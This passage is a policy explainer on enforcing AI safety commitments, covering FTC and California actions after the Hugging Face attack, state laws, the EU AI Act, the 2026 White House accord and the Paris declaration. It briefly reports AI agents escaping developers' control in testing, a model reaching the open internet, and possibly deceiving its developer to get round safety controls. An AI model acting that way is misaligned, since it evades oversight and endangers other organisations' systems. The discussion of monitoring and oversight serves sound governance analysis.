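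The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may be looking for deception by comparing what the companies told customers with what they did. The agency can also act against unfair practices, even if a company promised nothing. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that on 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies received similar demands. The investigation also covers METR, the non-profit that helped analyse the Hugging Face attack. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, had said in September that records showed the AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. If he is right, a company would find it harder to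 blame a rogue model.

By early November the FTC had not brought a case against either company, and an investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law. But Anthropic had already warned investors, in the documents for its stock market listing, that the investigation could be expensive and could force the company to change how it designs its models.

### California's case against OpenAI

States have their own consumer protection laws, and California used one to sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The case tests whether a company's general safety assurances can bind it.

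The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments and under constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards.

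IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes California's two claims against OpenAI. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, which concerns harm to a whole community and does not depend on any promise. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

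California wants a court order that changes OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. With two named defendants, the maximum would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents and $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at only $1,250 per violation.

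The investigation has already produced information that a voluntary report might have left out. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The office had served a subpoena on 1 October, as the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced. The state complains that OpenAI responded mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

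Private groups can also use the Unfair Competition Law, within limits. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other advocacy groups, is against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups seek a court order because only public officials can collect civil penalties under this law. They must also show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, which is difficult when no AI model has attacked them.

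OpenAI signed a binding agreement that included security commitments when California Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites POLITICO. One commitment was to have an internal committee review each model's safety and security. Bonta could ask for this without going to court because OpenAI needed his approval. He does not have that leverage over most developers.

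### Codes as evidence of reasonable care

Negligence law lets people who have suffered harm sue whoever carelessly caused it. Suppose criminals use the untested model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. In most American states it would have to prove four things:

- The developer had a duty to take reasonable care to protect others from this kind of harm.
- It failed to take that care.
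- The failure caused the shutdown.
- The hospital suffered a loss that the law compensates.

A voluntary code can help with the second point. The hospital could show the court the White House commitments, the G7 code and rival companies' system cards, and argue that careful developers bring in outside testers. The developer's own promise would also help, because it suggests the company knew of the danger and thought the precaution practical. But the promise would not settle the question, since a company may promise more than reasonable care requires.

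The same evidence can protect a developer. If it did everything in a respected code, it can argue that nobody could reasonably have expected more. Courts give this argument weight but do not have to accept it. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the two tugs' owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

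Negligence law can deal with inadequate codes as well as breaches of a code. A court could decide that every AI developer followed the usual practice and that the practice was still careless.

The hospital would still have to show that outside testers would probably have found the danger, and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. The developer would blame the criminals. If the hospital lost only income, many courts would refuse to compensate it at all. The hospital could also sue only after the harm was done. A company worth $10 billion cannot pay for an epidemic that costs $1 trillion, so the threat of being sued gives it too little reason to prevent one.

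### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the closest American equivalent to a voluntary code with legal force. Since 1 January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

National Law Review's *Client Alert* (2026) sets out the thresholds. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

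| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and review it every year | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, normally every three months | Large frontier developers |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | All frontier developers |
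| Refrain from punishing staff who disclose catastrophic risks | All frontier developers |

The duty to report on internal use fills a gap in the White House commitments. But the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations can exclude capable models. DeepSeek probably trained R1, a rival to OpenAI's o1, with only a few per cent of that amount.

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its compliance, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, though employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for raising concerns.

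If the company in the example had put its sentence about independent experts in its framework, releasing the untested model would have broken the law. The Attorney General would not have had to find a customer who was misled or a hospital that was harmed. But SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it uses outside assessors, so the company could have written that it consults them "where appropriate" and released the model without breaking the law.

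The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for companies of this size. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million and 0.005% for one that takes in $20 billion. For the larger developer, an early launch could be worth much more than the penalty. A public finding that the company broke its commitments might well cost it more than the penalty would.

California's suit against OpenAI does not rest on SB 53. The Hugging Face attack may not count as a critical safety incident under that law, because loss of control over a model qualifies only if it causes death or injury. The state might find it easier to argue that the model deceived its own developer to get round safety controls, which also qualifies. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security,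 according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's model. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

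Illinois has added an outside check. From 2028, developers there face annual independent audits of their compliance, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. This could differ substantially from California, where an official who suspects that a company skipped its outside tests has to investigate, because an Illinois auditor should be checking every year even if no one suspects a problem.

The audits check compliance rather than adequacy, so an auditor could confirm that outside experts spent the promised two weeks on a model without knowing whether two weeks was long enough. With annual audits, the model might also have been on sale for months before the audit began.

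### The EU's code of practice

The EU combined a voluntary code with a binding law, the AI Act, which places duties on every company that provides a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

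The Act describes these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing and following the code is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act, but companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance in another way.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, arguing in 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it complies on copyright and transparency.

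Signatories to the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators examine their most advanced models. Exceptions apply, for instance, if a company has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator, or if its new model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The company in the example was only in a hurry, so neither of these exceptions would apply to it.

The model duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. If its AI Office suspected that the company had skipped the outside evaluation, it could now go through several steps:

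1. It asks the company for documents. An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.
2. If the documents are not enough, it evaluates the model itself.
3. It orders the company to correct the problem, or restricts the model's access to the European market.
4. It fines the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The fine is for breaking the Act, so a signatory that departs from the code could still avoid a fine by showing that it met its legal duties in another way.

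Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thought businesses faced a greater danger from being ordered to stop using a system until they could prove compliance than from fines.

The AI Office took the first of these steps within a month, when it sent its first requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of questions covered security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations, which is the promise in the example. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of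 the world's most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. No fine on a model developer had become public by early December.

The AI Office will often depend on insiders. An engineer who knows that the outside tests never took place can report this anonymously through a secure inbox. A business that builds products on the model can also file a complaint. An ordinary user has fewer options, because the public complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers.

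### One promise under each route

The table follows the promise that independent experts will test every major model before release.

| Route | Who acts | What they must show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments alone | Nobody | Nothing | Bad publicity |
| Federal deception law | The FTC | The promise was likely to mislead customers and mattered to them | An order to stop; large penalties for breaking the order |
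| California's Unfair Competition Law | The Attorney General, or private parties who lost money or property | The business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent | A court order and the return of money; for the state, also up to $2,500 per violation |
| Negligence | A person or organisation that suffered harm | Skipping the tests was careless and caused the harm | Compensation |
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | The published framework promised outside tests and the company skipped them | Up to $1 million per violation |
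| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York's Attorney General | The company broke the Act's rules on publishing and following its safety protocols | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | An independent auditor | The company's records do not match its duties | An adverse audit |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The company did not adequately evaluate the model and reduce its risks | An order, restricted market access, or a fine of up to 3% of turnover |

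In the EU, a company has a legal duty even if it has made no promise. Negligence law also applies without a promise, but only after someone has been harmed.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

Under SB 53, California enforces a framework that the company wrote. The law lists subjects that the framework must cover, such as how the developer sets its risk thresholds, but does not set the thresholds itself. A developer that promises to stop if its model takes over 10% of a mock company network has made a much stricter promise than one that would stop at 90%, but California can hold each developer only to its own threshold.

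SB 53 also allows a company to change the number by rewriting its framework, if it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it does not require companies to keep such pledges.

Legal force may make promises weaker. A company's lawyers know that a precise sentence in a framework can cost $1 million and that a vague one probably can't, so they will tend to prefer the vague one. An AI company that would have promised six weeks of outside testing in 2023 might now promise "appropriate external input". Minimum standards would reduce this problem, but officials would have to know enough about AI to write them.

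### Regulators with limited staff and information

A regulator can challenge a company's safety tests only if it has staff who understand them, and the companies hire many of the same people. The EU has appointed a panel of 60 independent experts to support its AI Office and national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. It also relies on member states to give their own authorities enough staff. California's Attorney General was still building an AI oversight programme in early 2026, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

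Expertise is of limited use without information. OpenAI missed warning signs about its own models for weeks, and the FTC and California began their investigations only after the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator that reads quarterly reports is unlikely to notice such a problem before the company's own engineers do.

Economic or political pressure may also make officials hesitate to use their powers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), investors put $366 billion into AI-related companies in California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The state still sued OpenAI. In Europe, the pressure comes from abroad. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. Chloé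 Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were likely to set the tone for years.

### Laws that governments delay or withdraw

Governments can break promises too. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A company that gambled on a delay therefore did better than one that spent money earlier than necessary to meet the original deadline of August 2026.

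The United States went further and withdrew its rules altogether. Those rules came from an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the largest models tell the federal government how they were protecting their model weights and what their red-teaming had found. This turned parts of the White House commitments into legal duties for developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that California later adopted.

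President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished its proposed regulation requiring regular reports. The federal duty to disclose red-team results had lasted less than 15 months. Companies could still share the results voluntarily.

SB 53 is harder to undo than an executive order, because a president can cancel an order alone but repealing a statute takes a vote in the legislature. Congress could still override SB 53 with a federal law. Bonta's office counts three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, and it opposed all of them. Several bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and tests before release, but Tam notes that none has become law. If Congress blocked the state laws without passing one of these bills, American developers would again be following their safety frameworks by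 choice, except where deception or negligence law could apply.

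## Who thinks voluntary codes are enough, and who does not?

The Trump administration and several technology executives think voluntary codes are the best way to govern frontier AI for now. Many academics and policy researchers want binding rules, and some see the codes as first drafts of those rules. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, but their leaders also asked for laws or shared limits that year.

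### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) The executives were the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

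The text takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
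3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

If a model under test reaches the open internet, the first layer should raise an alarm. If the alarm was faulty, the internal team or the auditor should already have noticed, and the board should ask why they didn't. But the company doesn't have to tell the public, and the accord has no penalties and no named enforcer. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that it also has no common auditor or testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

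All of the six companies except xAI had signed the 2023 White House commitments. The accord is much shorter than the 2023 text and leaves out public reports, labels on AI-generated content and the protection of model weights. But it is stronger on supervision, because it includes an auditor of a company's controls and a board committee, which the 2023 commitments lacked. It also covers training, whereas the 2023 red-teaming promise applied to public releases.

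Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, reported that the companies had also agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. The third layer requires less, since a yearly visit from an auditor would satisfy it. The idea of embedding evaluators comes from a separate proposal that Amodei made earlier in September and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to adopt.

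No common standard had become public by early December. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not explain how it would operate. In late November, Altman cited the promise to set standards when he backed a proposal for shared limits on AI development.

### Speed and expertise

Supporters of the accord value its speed. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, called it "far better than waiting years for some international agreement that would probably never happen". He has a point about international agreements. According to Sanger, the Biden administration took about 18 months to get China to agree to one sentence saying that humans rather than AI should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

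But a government can also act alone. President Biden signed his executive order on AI about three months after the first voluntary commitments, and California's SB 53 is already in force. How fast governments can act depends a lot on whether they use a treaty, a statute or an executive order.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also welcomed the accord, with reservations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought other questions about governing frontier AI remained open. Zuckerberg said the audits and reviews should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended.

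Aalok Mehta of the think tank CSIS, who used to work on AI policy at Google, said in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that companies might keep such a promise because they want people to trust their products, and because many of their employees see advanced models before the public does and worry about the dangers. OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence for his view, since the company acted on safety concerns and no law required it to. It could decide differently next time, though, especially if a rival were about to release something better.

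Companies know their own models best, which is a reason to consult them but does not settle who should make the final decision. Drug companies know more about their medicines than regulators do and still need approval to sell them. Sanger made this comparison and added that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data centre than to release a model. He also pointed out that Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft. That example is less clear-cut, because the American aviation regulator lets Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, though it can take that work back.

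### Innovation and competition with China

The administration also objects to compulsory oversight in principle. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets AI companies voluntarily share their most advanced cybersecurity models with the government. Fortune (2026) quotes the White House as saying that oversight of all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

A government may interfere with companies even if it has published no rules for them. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a system of case-by-case interventions with few published standards, which leaves companies unsure what officials expect. A company might find it easier to plan around a statute, even one it dislikes, than to guess what officials want.

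The administration's most important argument is that regulation would help China to overtake the United States. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Whether the argument is right depends partly on how far ahead American developers are and how much a particular rule would delay them. An incident report may take an engineer a few days, whereas a licence could hold up a model for months.

The argument also applies to voluntary safeguards if companies take them seriously. If an auditor finds a fault and the company delays a model for a month, it loses that month whether it hired the auditor because of a law or a promise. A law adds paperwork and the risk that officials will block a model for bad reasons. A promise is less burdensome mainly because the company can drop it when keeping it becomes difficult, which is what worries the critics.

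Part of the disagreement is about values, and more research on AI would not settle it. Suppose two officials agree that compulsory outside tests would delay every American model by two months and cut a yearly risk of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. One might consider the delay worthwhile, while the other might think that a two-month lead over China matters more.

### The risk of fixing the wrong rules

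Early laws can be badly designed. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President J.D. Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could squander the benefits of AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*. Rules with thresholds based on training computation can become outdated, because a capable model such as DeepSeek's R1 can fall below California's threshold. Companies can correct a voluntary code at their next meeting, without the vote needed to change a statute.

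Brookings, a Washington think tank, has published one proposal for addressing this problem, which would limit regulation at first to a few severe risks that officials can clearly define and measure: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. A narrow law would do less damage if it turned out to be wrong. But these risks are hard to measure, so the law might have to require tests and reports rather than set a maximum level of danger. Legislators could also leave the technical details to a code that is easier to revise, as the EU did.

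### The case against relying on promises

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, has written that "power does not regulate itself" and objects that companies are writing the terms of their own supervision. He argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the pact leaves companies free to define its scope and scale.

The wording of the accord supports him. Luiza Jarovsky, who studies AI governance, noted that it does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or give a way to measure them, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the accord "deeply unimpressive" because companies can decide for themselves what counts as safe and face no stated consequences for a breach.

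A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, compared the accord with the agreements they used to negotiate, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies write that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the official argues that a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can prove that a company has broken a belief.

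That criticism is a little too strong. Near the end of the text, the signatories also write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Mehta argued that the FTC could treat a broken public commitment as deceptive, and the FTC could quote this sentence in such a case. It would still struggle to show that a company's controls were not "robust".

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, summarised the accord as an agreement "not to be regulated", followed by "Trust us". This summary is unfair because the text allows for future laws, but it may turn out to be accurate. Mehta, who was more sympathetic, said nobody planned to turn the accord into law in the near future.

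Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News that without regulators to follow up, voluntary agreements "will never work", because they have not worked before. The record is more mixed. Many companies kept their promise to label pictures and sound, and the largest companies published safety reports. His claim holds up better for promises that are burdensome to keep, since several developers weakened their pledges to pause.

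In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) argues that competition weakens voluntary limits for countries as well as companies. A company with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind, he writes, so "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them". He wants a global agreement with independent checks, and points out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But fear of retaliation may explain this better than any agreement does, and a country that trained a dangerous AI model in secret would face no obvious equivalent threat.

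### Do promises delay laws?

Critics also fear that a voluntary code makes a law seem less urgent. This danger is real in principle, and Canada's industry department warned about it in the 1990s. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, Morar and Trivedi (2023) raised a different concern, that toothless self-regulation would anger members of Congress and might lead to ill-conceived laws.

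More than three years later, Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI safety. This is consistent with the fear that voluntary codes delay legislation, but it does not prove it, because nobody knows how quickly legislators would have acted without the codes. President Trump opposed broad restrictions, and Canada's bill died because a parliamentary session ended. California and New York passed laws even though most leading developers had already signed voluntary commitments.

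### Are codes drafts for laws?

A voluntary code can help before a law exists, because companies find out which practices are feasible and legislators can copy the best ones. Some of the people behind the 2023 commitments saw them this way. *Moving AI governance forward*, published by OpenAI, describes them as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, told Sanger that his colleagues knew voluntary pledges "would not be enough", which is why Biden's executive order followed.

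If the commitments were drafts of later laws, some of them should have appeared in those laws. The table compares the commitments with the EU's AI Act and two California laws, SB 53 and a 2024 law on AI-generated content.

| 2023 commitment | Later legal duty |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | EU: test the most advanced models. California: publish an account of risk assessments and follow it |
| Sharing information | Both: report serious incidents, but to the government rather than to other developers |
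| Protecting weights | EU: secure the most advanced models adequately. California: publish security practices for unreleased weights and follow them |
| Rewards for outsiders who find faults | None |
| Labelling | EU: mark AI-generated content, including text. California: large providers mark pictures, video and sound, and offer a detection tool |
| Public reports | California: publish a report on each new frontier model |
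| Research on harm to society | None |
| Useful applications | None |

Four of the eight commitments became recognisable legal duties, and a fifth became one in a different form. Two of the three that were left out, on research and useful applications, were so broad that an inspector could hardly have checked them.

The resemblance does not prove that legislators copied the commitments. The European Parliament had voted on its version of the AI Act five weeks before the White House announced the commitments, and researchers were recommending similar practices that spring. The central duty in SB 53, to publish a safety framework and follow it, is closer to the companies' own policies and the 2024 Seoul commitments. The idea that codes are drafts of later laws therefore fits California fairly well and the EU less well. At the federal level, Biden's order briefly made the draft law, until Trump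 revoked the order.

Voluntary standards have gained force before without a treaty. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), also by Wheeler, cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore its standards risk being blacklisted, which makes banks wary of them. National regulators likewise enforce the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Wheeler wants similar enforcement for AI standards, and wants governments and civil society to help write them.

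The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) also predicts that the new accord will work only with binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. The accord mentions future laws but sets no deadline or trigger for them. The companies could have promised, for example, to support a law if any of them missed two audits in a row. Without a commitment like this, the drafters can put off a final version for as long as they like.

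### AI companies that asked for limits

Several leaders of AI companies made their own requests when they met the G7 leaders at Evian, France, in June 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body. Amodei asked countries not to "splinter" into different sets of rules, and Altman told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

In September, Amodei went further and argued that the most effective way to slow development until safeguards caught up was to regulate every American frontier company, with compulsory transparency and outside audits. Altman agreed that month that development needed to slow down, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". The three men's companies signed the accord two weeks later, but as Marcus pointed out, it did not mention slowing down. OpenAI also asked California to require closer monitoring of models during training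 and testing.

The most specific proposal came on 22 November from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He wanted developers to agree on a limit that no model could pass until researchers had reached a defined milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports his warning that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that safety work might not keep up.

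Pachocki suggested basing the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, or small piece of text. The calculation works as follows:

1. Give the model a text and note the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For three tokens, these might be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.
2. Multiply the probabilities. The result here is 1/64.
3. Take the cube root, because there are three tokens, and turn the fraction upside down. The cube root of 1/64 is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4.

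On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so the companies might agree not to train a model whose perplexity is below a certain number.

A numerical limit would be a big change from the 2023 codes, which had none. But the companies would need to test their models on the same secret text, because a model does better on text it has already seen. They would also have to adjust for differences in how they divide text into tokens. Extra training or new tools can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, which may be why Pachocki wanted other measurements too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

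Anthropic also wants coordination. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes the company's call for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". "Lawful" probably refers to competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so the companies may need the government's help even for a limit they all want.

Critics doubt that these requests are selfless. Wheeler called the standards proposal "obviously self-serving", because companies can sell the same product everywhere if all countries have the same rules. He warned that purely technical standards would offer "the appearance of accountability but without substance". A shared limit might also protect the leading companies, since newcomers could catch up but not overtake them, though it would also stop the leaders from extending their lead.

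A company can propose a good rule for selfish reasons, so it is more useful to ask whether the company still supports the rule once the details make it expensive. Congress may soon test this. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and lawmakers are discussing new AI safety rules that would probably put them in conflict with Trump.

### The Paris declaration

Governments had the same argument over a declaration on 9 November 2026. The Élysée published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and Government.nl published it as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The first signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026).

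The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of serious incidents and build ways to shut their models down. Governments and companies would also develop a common method of assessing risks, with a public collection of results in a standard format. That would address a weakness of earlier codes by letting customers compare models.

The declaration is still voluntary. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked enforcement power, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). But unlike the White House accord, the declaration calls on governments to develop legal frameworks, to give companies certainty and protect citizens if AI causes large-scale damage.

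The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier. Microsoft signed the declaration in Paris but not the White House accord. Britain's prime minister took part in the meeting and wanted to raise international standards at the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister supported closer cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways.

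Some American objections to international agreements barely apply to this one. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published a warning that a badly designed agreement to limit American AI could undermine the peace and security it was meant to promote. The Paris signatories set no such limit. The warning would apply much more directly to a global version of Pachocki's proposal.

The declaration's effect also varies by country. Finland, France and the Netherlands are in the EU, where the AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. If a company breaks its Paris promise on testing in those countries, the European Commission can investigate whether it has also broken the law. Canada's comparable bill did not pass and has not been replaced, so its government would have to rely mainly on persuasion.
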